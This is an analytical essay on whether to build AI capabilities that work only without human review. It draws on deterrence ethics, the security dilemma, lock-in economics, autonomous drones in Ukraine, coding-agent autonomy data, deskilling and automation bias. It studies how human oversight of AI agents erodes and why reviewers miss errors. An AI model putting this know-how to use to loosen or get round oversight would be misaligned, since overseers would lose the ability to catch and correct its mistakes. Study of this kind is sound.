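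In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a state may break even the rule against killing civilians in a *supreme emergency*, when a danger is both imminent and far worse than ordinary defeat, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people. Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* lists him among several philosophers who treat certain acts as absolutely forbidden but may allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe.

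Walzer's example was the British bombing of German cities. He thought it might have been defensible while Britain stood almost alone against the Nazis and had no other way of hitting back. But the raids continued until 1945 and killed most of their civilian victims after the danger of defeat had passed.

Few uses of AI would meet Walzer's standard. A bank losing money to a faster trader falls far short of it, and even an attack on a power grid might not meet it. The standard is also hard to apply to building a system, because it requires imminent danger and a developer has to start long before the danger is imminent. Defenders of the argument can reply that building a system kills nobody, so it needs less justification than using one. That seems fair, but it justifies building only if using the system could one day be right.

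### Keeping it in reserve

An obvious compromise is to build the system and leave it off until an attack comes. On some assumptions this is much better than running it all the time. Suppose the chance of a serious attack in any year is 5 per cent:

| | Running all year | Switched on only in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Damage prevented if an attack comes | $800 million | $500 million, because it starts late |
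| Expected saving per year | $40 million | $25 million |
| Yearly chance of a mistake costing outsiders $2 billion | 3% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm to outsiders per year | $60 million | $10 million |

With these invented numbers, running the system all year does more harm than good, but keeping it in reserve is a net benefit. The benefit should exceed the harm by a wide margin, because harm to outsiders ought to count for more than an equal loss to the people the system protects.

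The difficulty is switching the reserve system on in time. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, 18 minutes passed before a person began to look at what the agent was doing. In that time the attackers in the example would have seized 36 substations. If losing that many is already a disaster, the operator has to leave the system running or let it start by itself, and then it isn't really in reserve. If the operator has many hours to respond, ordinary review is enough. A reserve is useful when people have time to decide to switch it on but not to make 120 separate decisions.

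The operator must also test the system, protect it from theft and resist using it for lesser problems. A secret reserve cannot deter an attack, so the operator may want to announce it. The announcement would be a threat, and philosophers have debated whether people may threaten to do something that would be wrong to do.

### Kavka's paradox

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its enemy would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies, so the nation must actually intend to retaliate. If the enemy attacked anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Retaliating would be wrong, yet it seems right to form the intention to retaliate, because the intention will very likely prevent the attack.

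This conflicts with Kavka's *Wrongful Intentions Principle*: "To intend to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong." The principle is hard to give up. A man who sets out to murder his neighbour is no better a person because the neighbour dies of a heart attack first. Nor is he much better if he plans to kill the neighbour only in response to another insult, and the insult never comes.

Kavka replies that intentions usually matter because they lead to acts, whereas a deterrent intention has effects of its own. If it works, it prevents the only situation in which anyone would act on it. The person who forms it may have no desire at all to carry it out. He thinks the paradox arises when someone reasonably and correctly believes that:

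- preventing an extremely harmful and unjust act probably requires a real intention to harm innocent people if it happens;
- this intention would very likely prevent the act;
- the stakes are very large, and weighing the likely outcomes clearly favours having the intention;
- there would be conclusive moral reasons not to carry it out.

The third condition comes from Kavka's later book. In 1978 he had required that the threatened harm be smaller than or roughly equal to the harm it prevented. He expected few real situations to meet all four conditions, because bluffing usually has some chance of working.

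He also concluded that a fully rational and good person could not form the intention, since she would know she had decisive reasons not to act on it. She might therefore, he thought, have a duty to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education, until she was vengeful enough to mean the threat. Otherwise she could give control to people eager to retaliate, or to a machine programmed to do it automatically.

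### Risk instead of intention

McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence but thought the Wrongful Intentions Principle was a poor reason to oppose it. If the principle is absolute, a deterrent that keeps the peace forever is as wrong as a nuclear war. If it isn't absolute, the benefits of peace may outweigh it, and whether deterrence is wrong depends on its consequences.

He illustrates the problem with two imaginary countries. The leaders of Sinceria fully intend to retaliate if an enemy attacks. The leaders of Incertia have moral doubts and deliberately leave the question open, but their enemies sense this and are more likely to attack. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 per cent for Sinceria and 10 per cent for Incertia, and that their leaders would then retaliate with probabilities of 90 and 50 per cent. The overall chance of retaliation is 0.9 per cent in Sinceria and 5 per cent in Incertia.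 The principle condemns only Sinceria, though Incertia is over five times as likely to commit the massacre. (The percentages are invented, but the reasoning is McMahan's.)

McMahan also imagines a leader who alone can release the weapons and will certainly never do so, but whose officers and enemies all believe the threat. He thinks this leader should bluff. Real governments can't do the same, because missile crews must be willing to fire when ordered and politicians can't campaign on a promise to bluff.

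McMahan concludes that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that carries such a risk. This duty can be outweighed, and its force depends on how large the risk is and what would happen without the policy.

In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, David Lewis (1984) accepted Kavka's paradox but denied that American nuclear deterrence was an example of it. After an attack, no president could know that retaliation would achieve nothing except revenge, because it might still disarm the enemy or stop the war. The forces could therefore intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right. Lewis thought this was frightening enough to deter anyone, so any more wicked intention would be needlessly dangerous. He also rejected David Gauthier's argument that carrying out a threat is rational if it was rational to make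 it. Lewis held that making a threat and carrying it out are separate acts, and that the first can be right when the second is wrong.

### Threatening to release an unsupervised system

Applying this debate to AI extends it beyond its original subject, and the grid operator's reserve fits it only loosely. The operator threatens to block an attack on its own network. If switching the system on would be right, nobody intends anything wrong and there is no paradox. A closer parallel would be a government that threatened to send unsupervised agents into the attacking country's networks, knowing the agents would probably shut down hospitals and water supplies.

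Even this differs from a nuclear threat, because nobody has to intend the worst of the harm. Missiles mostly do what their crews intend, but an unsupervised agent may cause damage that no one chose, and may do so after a false alarm. The Wrongful Intentions Principle hardly applies to accidents, so McMahan's principle, which concerns the risk people take rather than what they intend, is the better guide here.

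Bluffing would be easier with software, which needs no missile crews. A government could claim to have such agents and never connect them to anything, but its enemies would know how easy this was. To convince them, the government might have to let the agents launch automatically, as Kavka's machines would. Then no one could refuse to launch, even if a president who had sincerely threatened something terrible changed her mind when the moment came.

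Lewis's solution also works less well, because a carefully supervised cyberattack may not be terrifying in the way that restrained nuclear retaliation is. But a government could still threaten sanctions or conventional force, and it would have to show that none of these was enough before claiming to need unsupervised agents.

Walzer defended nuclear deterrence by saying that "we threaten evil in order not to do it". McMahan found this absurd, because a country without nuclear weapons cannot use them. Similarly, a defender who wants to be sure it never releases an unsupervised system should not build one. So the argument for keeping one in reserve has to rest on what it would stop other people from doing.

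### Forge on weapons for defence

Forge, whose case against weapons research appeared earlier, accepts that defence can justify fighting and even making weapons. In Galliott and Forge (2021), *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he says Soviet factories were clearly justified in building T-34 tanks to fight the Germans. But he argues that defence can't justify designing the tank, because the design outlasts the war. Soviet forces later used T-34s to crush uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956.

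Forge also denies that any weapon is defensive by nature. *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983. Reagan apparently wanted protection from a Soviet first strike, but the Soviets feared that the United States would strike first and use the shield to stop their remaining missiles. Weapons built to deter can also be used for other purposes. The United States rearmed cruise missiles that had been deployed against the Warsaw Pact and fired them in the Gulf Wars.

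The problem with approving of the factories but not the design is that somebody had to design the T-34 before the war. If Soviet designers had followed Forge's advice, the factories would have had only older tanks to make. Forge would like everyone to stop designing weapons, but the argument from defensive necessity is about what a defender should do when an attacker keeps designing them.

Jai Galliott, a specialist in military ethics, argues that a ban would leave nobody with autonomous weapons to use against other people's, and that less reputable manufacturers might take up the work. He also thinks people with more power and resources have a greater duty to deal with problems. Forge answers that people are to blame for providing the means of harm but not for failing to prevent harm. This is their deepest disagreement. Whether failing to prevent harm is blameworthy probably depends on who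 fails to prevent it. A private engineer may be free to stay out of weapons work, but a government or a grid operator has accepted the job of protecting people and can't excuse itself so easily. An AI developer is more like the engineer until it takes on such a job.

Forge himself has allowed for emergencies. In *The Morality of weapons research*, he described an engineer's duty not to provide the means of harm as less than absolute. In the Kalashnikov article, he suggested that scientists should do weapons research only under an immediate threat. They would keep the patents, license the work to the state until the threat passed, and have any remaining weapons destroyed. He admitted this might be utopian. By 2021, he was saying that a moral person should never do such research.

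His licensing scheme is more realistic for AI than for rifles, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw access when the emergency ends. But a defender under attack will want a copy that no outside company can switch off, as the Department of War had.

Waiting for an immediate threat is harder. Leo Szilard, a physicist who feared a Nazi atomic bomb, pushed for research from 1935, but the Americans had working bombs only in 1945, when Germany was no longer a threat. Szilard and other scientists asked the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited island, but it ignored them and dropped two on Japanese cities. The project started too late for the emergency its founders feared, and it continued after that emergency had ended. Defenders of building can fairly say that Szilard couldn't have known this in 1935 and that betting on German failure would have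 been reckless. But the same uncertainty means that nobody who builds for an emergency can promise that the result will be used only for that emergency.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known analysis of the *security dilemma* in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He explains that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but any navy able to do that could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies. Peaceful states can therefore frighten each other into an arms race that none of them wants.

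Unsupervised AI could have the same effect. An agent that quickly finds weaknesses in its owner's software can also find them in a rival's, since both often use the same programs. The rival sees a fast attacker and removes its own safeguards to keep up. The first side's preparations then help create the dangerous opponent it was worried about.

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones:

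| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others can't tell them apart | Peaceful states behave like aggressors, and crises easily become wars | States threaten each other somewhat but can usually feel secure |
| Others can tell them apart | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can arm differently and get some warning | Peaceful states have little to fear |

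A defender of building can accept all of this and reply that the threat remains. Jervis himself says that peaceful states will want offensive weapons when attack has a great advantage, because pure defence becomes too expensive. A state that could not survive a first blow can't safely wait to see whether one comes. Refusing to build may also fail to reassure rivals, since they can't easily confirm it.

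The more constructive reply is to build something visibly defensive, such as an agent that can act only on its owner's network. That would help if rivals could check the restriction. The difference between attack and defence is often visible from outside with tanks and forts, but with AI it may lie mostly in the permissions an operator gives the agent, which a rival can't see and the operator can change in minutes.

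Jervis's history also shows how people can wrongly assume that speed decides the outcome. Before 1914, European leaders believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so they rushed to mobilise. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead. A similar mistake about AI would lead careful people to give up safeguards without gaining anything.

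Resilience can also reduce the pressure to give up safeguards. In the dispute over whether the United States should rush to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents believed the country had enough margin to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought that letting the Soviets get the bomb first would mean almost certain catastrophe. A power grid that can recover in a day gives its operator a similar margin, which makes it easier to keep the safeguards on.

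### When the argument would succeed

Defensive necessity is a claim about particular attackers, systems and alternatives, so evidence can count against it. Its four premises, together with Forge's and Jervis's objections, suggest six tests:

| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is real | Attackers have the capability, or are likely to have it before a safer defence is ready | Attacks still depend on slow work by people |
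| Speed decides | In trials with equal budgets, reviewed defences suffer lasting damage that the unreviewed one prevents | Lasting damage takes longer than review |
| No safer means is enough | Pre-approved rules, isolation and fast repair fail in the same trials | One of them prevents nearly as much harm |
| The harm is proportionate | Tests put a low enough limit on the harm to outsiders, including harm from false alarms | Nobody can say how bad a mistake could be |
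| Building does not create the threat | Rivals can verify the system's limits and keep their own safeguards | Rivals drop safeguards in response |
| The system can be retired | Operators shut it down in drills, and outsiders confirm that they have deleted every copy | It stays on, or copies spread |

Anyone who wants to build the capability should set the passing criteria before the trials begin, because afterwards almost any result can look like a reason to continue.

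Proportionality is likely to be the hardest condition to establish. In the earlier example, the reserve system prevented $500 million of damage each time it was needed and risked a $2 billion mistake. It does more good than harm only if the chance of that mistake is below 25 per cent each time somebody switches it on. Eleven independent, realistic exercises without such a mistake would show this with 95 per cent confidence. If the worst mistake would cost $500 billion, the chance has to be below 0.1 per cent, and the operator would need about 3,000 clean exercises. It could run that many only in simulation, and would then have to show that the simulation resembled a real attack. The argument is therefore much more likely to succeed for a system that can do only limited damage than for one that could cause a catastrophe.

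## Does building a capability lead to using it without safeguards?

An operator that builds an unsupervised system for an emergency has to be able to stop using it afterwards. Similarly, a plan to build a capability first and decide about safeguards later works only if the developer can still choose to add them. People who would refuse to build the capability doubt that the choice will still be open. They expect customers and rivals to adapt to the faster system until going back to the slower one costs more than anyone will pay.

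Building a technology can lead people to keep using it. Much of the world still types on a keyboard layout that an American inventor designed in the 1870s. But armies gave up blinding lasers when they had hardly any, and Sweden changed an established practice when it moved all its traffic to the other side of the road in one morning. A developer therefore needs to know which of these cases its capability resembles.

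### How an early lead can decide a choice

Economists call a process *path-dependent* if early choices affect which later choices are available or affordable. The standard model comes from the economist Brian Arthur's paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which the Austrian research institute IIASA issued in 1983 and a journal published in 1989.

Arthur begins with an island where cars have just arrived and people may drive on either side of the road. Drivers don't mind which side they use, but each side becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Traffic is mixed at first. Then one side gets ahead, perhaps because of something as small as a dog running into the road. Later drivers join that side, and eventually everyone drives there.

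In the full model, technologies A and B compete for users who arrive one at a time, in random order, and keep whatever they choose. Some users prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology also improves with every person who adopts it. Take a user who would value A at a and B at b if nobody had adopted either, with a larger than b. Each earlier adopter adds r to a technology's value. If nA people have chosen A and nB have chosen B, this user picks B when

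b + r × nB > a + r × nA, or nB − nA > (a − b)/r.

If some people prefer A by 10 and each adopter adds 0.5 to a technology's value, those people start choosing B once its lead passes 20 adopters. Every new adopter then adds to B's lead, and the market is locked in.

Arthur was not writing about AI, so applying his model here is only an illustration. Suppose A is work that people review and B is work that nobody reviews. Unreviewed work may pay better as it spreads, since toolmakers design for it and customers get used to its delivery times. A careful new firm that prefers reviewed work by 10 will then choose unreviewed work once 21 more firms use it than use reviewed work, even though the firm's own preference has not changed.

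Suppose half of all new firms are careful in this way and the other half prefer unreviewed work just as strongly. Reviewed and unreviewed work are then equally likely to win, and on average about 440 firms will choose before the market locks in. Giving reviewed work a head start of ten firms raises its chance to 74 per cent. Intervening later is much more expensive. When unreviewed work leads by 100 firms, a careful firm that chooses it gains 50 from its popularity and gives up only 10, so persuading that firm to choose review would take a subsidy of more than 40. At a lead of 200, the subsidy would have to be more than 90.

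This is a good argument for acting early only if the contest between reviewed and unreviewed work is close. If 55 per cent of new firms prefer unreviewed work, reviewed work wins about 1.5 per cent of the time, and a head start of ten firms raises that only to 11 per cent. The contest is probably uneven in this way for safeguard-incompatible capabilities, because firms want them only to outpace rivals. Most firms would then choose to drop review however the contest began.

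Arthur's model also makes choices look more permanent than they often are. Users in the model can never switch technologies, whereas a firm can turn review back on. Arthur adds that both technologies can survive if the gains from popularity level off.

### Keyboards and reactors

The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur recounts that Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to make his machine's typing bars jam less often. Remington mass-produced the machine, employers bought it and typists learned it, and the layout stayed in use after jamming stopped being a problem. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David used this story to argue that a market can settle on an inferior standard and stay there. He cited US Navy tests suggesting that the extra speed of a rival keyboard, patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s, would repay the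 cost of retraining typists within ten days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's tests had poor controls and that Dvorak, who stood to profit, may have been involved in them. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists needed about a month of daily practice on the Dvorak keyboard to regain their old speed. After that they improved more slowly than colleagues who did extra practice on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that nobody had shown QWERTY to be a costly mistake. They argued that if it were, somebody could have made money by correcting it.

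They have the stronger argument about keyboards, but their reason for trusting markets doesn't carry over to safeguards. An employer with slow typists pays for the lost time, so she has a reason to look for a better keyboard. The owner of the agent fleet described earlier has no such reason to look for a safer option, because strangers bear the damage.

Robin Cowan described a more worrying case in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, known as light water, although some engineers thought gas or heavy water would suit power stations better. The US Navy had picked light water for its submarines and spent heavily on developing it. By the time electricity companies wanted reactors, light water was too far ahead for its rivals to catch up, and the Navy's choice had largely settled which kind the companies would use. Someone who builds an unsupervised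 system only for emergencies should worry that its head start could lead to everyday use in the same way.

The reactor case isn't conclusive, though. Canada kept building heavy-water reactors and Britain gas-cooled ones for decades, so the lock-in was incomplete. It is also hard to prove that the losing designs were better, because they never received as much development as the winner. Most historical claims of lock-in have this weakness.

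### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge's dilemma can be used to argue for refusing to build, because a technology is hard to control once it is entrenched, or for building in order to find out, because its effects are hard to predict beforehand. Collingridge thought people should prefer technologies whose faults they could detect quickly and correct easily, rather than refuse to build in general or rely on better forecasting. A capability that pays only without safeguards does badly by that standard, because the checks that would allow correction also make it worthless.

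His point about ignorance applies less well, because a developer can calculate before building whether anyone will have time to review the system's actions. People also sometimes know enough early and go ahead anyway. Several American workers died in 1924 while making the lead additive for petrol, and public health experts warned the following year that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Companies sold leaded petrol for decades, and Algeria, the last country to stop selling it for cars, did so in 2021.

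### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the best current test of whether partial autonomy leads to full autonomy. Pilots normally steer attack drones by radio, and the enemy can jam the signal. A drone that can navigate by itself keeps working despite the jamming. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that both armies now use drones with AI that recognises targets, navigates and guides the drone to them.

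An expert told GZERO Media in early 2025 that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment" at the front. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached a similar conclusion after more than a dozen interviews. But full autonomy was already an official aim in Ukraine. According to *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the Guardian, "We strive for full autonomy."

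Since then, there have been reports of two attacks in which no person approved the final strike. In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian forces had tested fully autonomous drones near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked Russian soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats the test as fact and says at least two soldiers died. But Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and notes that the government has not confirmed it. The public evidence for this test is therefore one drone developer's account. Officially, Ukraine doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without a person.

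The other attack is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the New York Times report, which relied on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes their findings, the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.

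There is good evidence that the drone killed three people and had a computer on board, although much of it comes from one side in the war. Whether the drone was fully autonomous depends on the definition. People chose the type of target, and the drone had to find one and reach it. It did not single out the people it killed. Headlines called the drone "fully autonomous", which is accurate about the flight but could mislead readers about how the target was chosen.

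McAuliffe, who studies weapons technology, wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but she thought hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years. The confirmed evidence so far is of armies automating one task after another and, in very few cases, removing the person completely.

It is harder to show that building the parts caused this, since jamming and a shortage of soldiers would push any army towards autonomy. But the parts made it much easier to remove the operator. Once a drone can recognise a target and guide itself there, the operator is needed mainly to give permission, and a software update could remove that requirement from many drones at once. Formal rules may not prevent that for long. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile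 with McAuliffe's description of drones that guide themselves to their targets.

Parts are also hard to withhold. The Nvidia minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone is not sold in Russia, but Ruberry notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) that resellers offer it.

### Approvals and interruptions

Office workers face less pressure than soldiers to remove human oversight, and there is much better data on what they do. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without approvals about twice as often as beginners. But Anthropic found that they also interrupted it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions behind them. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

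The automatic approvals suggest less supervision, but the interruptions suggest more. Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. A user who reviews each action before it runs can reject a bad one, so she seldom needs to interrupt. If she lets the agent run, she has to step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, because someone who had stopped paying attention would neither approve actions nor interrupt them.

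The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of careful supervision. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent in only 32 per cent of cases, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, which need more input. Automatic approval may have risen partly because the product asks for approval by default and some people discover the setting later. People who reach 750 sessions presumably like the agent, so the experienced group may have trusted it more from the start.

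Anthropic's own staff interrupted the agent less often over time, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among customers, those with more experience interrupted more often. The customer data compare people with different amounts of experience, while the staff figures follow one company as its models improved. If better models need less correction, the rise in interruptions may not last.

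The longest turns are the most telling evidence on whether building a capability leads to its use. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. At the pace in Zhu and colleagues' logs, an agent would make about 116 tool calls in 45 minutes. The increase was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than users were giving them, and that users gave them more as they came to trust the agent. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, possibly because many new users had joined.

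The capability came first, and its less supervised use then grew without any further decision by the developer. This is roughly what people who would refuse to build such capabilities predict. But most of these users gave up only advance approval of the agent's actions, which they can restore by changing a setting. Programmers can also test code before releasing it, so a late interruption often does no harm, whereas in securities trading it would be useless. Anthropic, which sells the agent, uses the findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. How well people catch mistakes when they only watch is a separate question.

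### Losing the skill to go back

Changing a setting restores review only if somebody can still do the reviewing. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that people keep the skill needed to oversee a task by doing the task, which is what they hand over to the AI. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts may gradually lose the feel for a missing clause that she got from drafting contracts herself.

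Some direct evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI before and after the clinics adopted it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of these patients before adoption and 22 per cent after. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months.

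A firm that loses its skilled reviewers could spend far more time without review, even if it is no more likely to drop review in the first place. Suppose a firm reviewing its agents' work has a 10 per cent chance each year of dropping review, and a firm without review has a 50 per cent chance each year of bringing it back. Over the long run, the firm will have review in 83 per cent of years. If its skilled reviewers have left and the chance of bringing review back falls to 5 per cent, it will have review in only 33 per cent of years, because its lapses last much longer.

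Loss of skill also strengthens the kind of lock-in Arthur described. As fewer people review, fewer people learn to do it, and reviewing becomes slower and more expensive for the firms that still want it. Students then have less reason to learn the work because there are fewer jobs in it.

The World Economic Forum's article recommends regular practice without the AI, as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. This is sensible, and a firm with a comfortable profit margin could afford it. But with a safeguard-incompatible capability, every hour that employees spend working by hand reduces the advantage the firm paid for. A firm that has already stopped reviewing is unlikely to pay people to stay good at it.

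### The ban on blinding lasers

Sometimes people give up a capability they know how to build. By the early 1990s, several countries were working on portable lasers that could permanently blind soldiers at a distance. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against them, and in October 1995 states agreed to ban them in a protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser the same month. The protocol took effect in 1998, and the United States, Russia and China have joined it. Armies have not adopted such weapons since.

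The protocol prohibits using or transferring these lasers but doesn't expressly forbid developing them. Development largely stopped anyway, because there was little point in paying for a weapon that nobody could use or sell. This supports the view that we should judge use rather than building, since a believable ban on use can also remove the reason to build. It also shows that states can act before a weapon has done much harm, which Collingridge's dilemma might lead one to doubt.

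But blinding lasers were unusually easy to give up. They did little that a rifle couldn't do, and the ban still let armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. No army had reorganised itself around them, and a country that obeyed the ban didn't risk losing a war to one that broke it. Many soldiers also found it repugnant to blind people for life.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the same convention without agreeing on binding rules. Small Wars Journal explains that the United States, China and Russia tend to resist such rules to keep their freedom of action and military edge. It argues that once an autonomous weapon proves effective in combat, reversing course becomes extremely hard. Blinding lasers never reached that stage. Governments were due to meet in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. By then, both armies in Ukraine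 had come to rely on drones with some autonomy.

### Forgetting how to build the bomb

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense", despite the common claim that they can't be. Building a bomb takes *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by practice and can't fully write down, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would be lost when they died. A later generation could still make nuclear weapons, but it would have to relearn much of the work through trial and error.

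In MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a chapter written with Spinardi begins its evidence with the first atomic bomb. In 1942, physicists thought only about six people were needed to work out the theory, and the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 staff, including secretaries. Within three years the technical staff numbered around 3,000, because casting explosives without bubbles and shaping plutonium turned out to be far harder than physicists had expected.

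Countries that tried to copy the bomb also had to learn these skills for themselves. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in 1945, yet its scientists needed four years to build a bomb. Britain took five, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still spent several years mastering it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models could not replace the judgement gained from working on real tests.

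MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge limits to this evidence. The copying countries had to produce uranium or plutonium as well as design a bomb, so their long delays don't measure the loss of design skill alone. Designers had an interest in stressing the value of tests, because a test ban would have threatened their work. Anyone starting again would know that a bomb is possible, could buy fast computers, and could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the pause would have to last perhaps two generations, and they don't rule out a quicker route to a crude weapon.

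An American experiment in the 1960s makes the quicker route look more likely. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who didn't know how nuclear weapons worked to design one from unclassified information. They produced a credible design in about three years. However, they never had to build it, and most of the Soviet and British difficulties arose during building.

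An AI capability would be harder to uninvent than a bomb. Building a bomb took skill that its blueprint didn't contain. Training a leading model also takes tacit knowledge, as the salaries of experienced researchers suggest, but anyone with a copy of the finished model can run it without knowing how its makers trained it. The model's weights already contain much of the skill that matters to its users.

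Losing expertise would make bombs harder to build after two generations without designers, but it also weakens safeguards. After a few years without reviewers, safe operation could be harder to restore.

### Which choices people can reverse

In Ritchie (2023), *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, giving up nuclear weapons for good involves unmaking a whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions. This helps to explain why a promise to stop is rarely enough by itself, as Google's abandoned pledge on weapons showed. But it leaves open why some systems come apart so much more easily than others. Much depends on what happens to whoever goes first:

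| | Cost to a party that gives it up alone | Substitute | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on the left in Sweden | Very high, until everyone switches | Driving on the right | Everyone switched on one morning in 1967 |
| Leaded petrol | Modest | Unleaded petrol | Countries gave it up over about fifty years |
| Blinding lasers | Small | Ordinary weapons | States banned them before armies adopted them |
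| Nuclear weapons | Possibly the loss of a deterrent | None as powerful | South Africa dismantled its bombs, and nine states have kept theirs |

Driving on the left in Sweden was as firmly locked in as anything in Arthur's model, and the government still reversed it. It could do so because everyone switched together and nobody wanted to switch back, since driving on the left was dangerous once the other cars were on the right. But if every AI firm brought back review on the same morning, each would gain an advantage by dropping it again the next day. Industry-wide safeguards therefore need continuing enforcement, even after everyone has adopted them.

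The availability of a substitute matters just as much. A driver who gives up leaded petrol still has a car that works, so regulators were asking for a modest sacrifice. The owner of a capability that is profitable only without safeguards has no such substitute. The owner is more likely to stop using it without safeguards if somebody invents a faster check, or if a rule slows every competitor equally.

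Finally, a choice to go without safeguards is easier to reverse before people depend on it. Someone using a coding agent at home can turn approvals back on immediately, but firms that have promised customers overnight delivery, dismissed their reviewers and connected their agents to one another's systems would have to undo all of that at once.

This supports the view that building a capability risks unsafeguarded use, but not that it makes such use inevitable. The risk is greatest where anyone who slows down loses out to rivals, no good substitute exists and the skills needed for review disappear. Capabilities that pay only without safeguards have the first two features almost by definition. A developer that builds one should therefore presume that unsafeguarded use will follow and will be hard to reverse, unless it has a specific reason to expect otherwise, such as an enforceable rule that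 also covers its rivals. Each customer's ability to switch the safeguards back on is not enough, because a customer that does so alone will lose business to those that don't.

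## Can safeguards work at machine speed?

The duty not to build a capability that pays only without safeguards applies only where speed and safeguards conflict. A person who reads every action is almost always too slow to avoid that conflict, and reviewers miss more than their employers tend to assume. Automatic checks can be much faster, but someone has to know in advance what to look for.

### What human reviewers miss

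Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

People who rely on a machine to alert them can do worse than people without one. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that pointed out events needing a response. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid.

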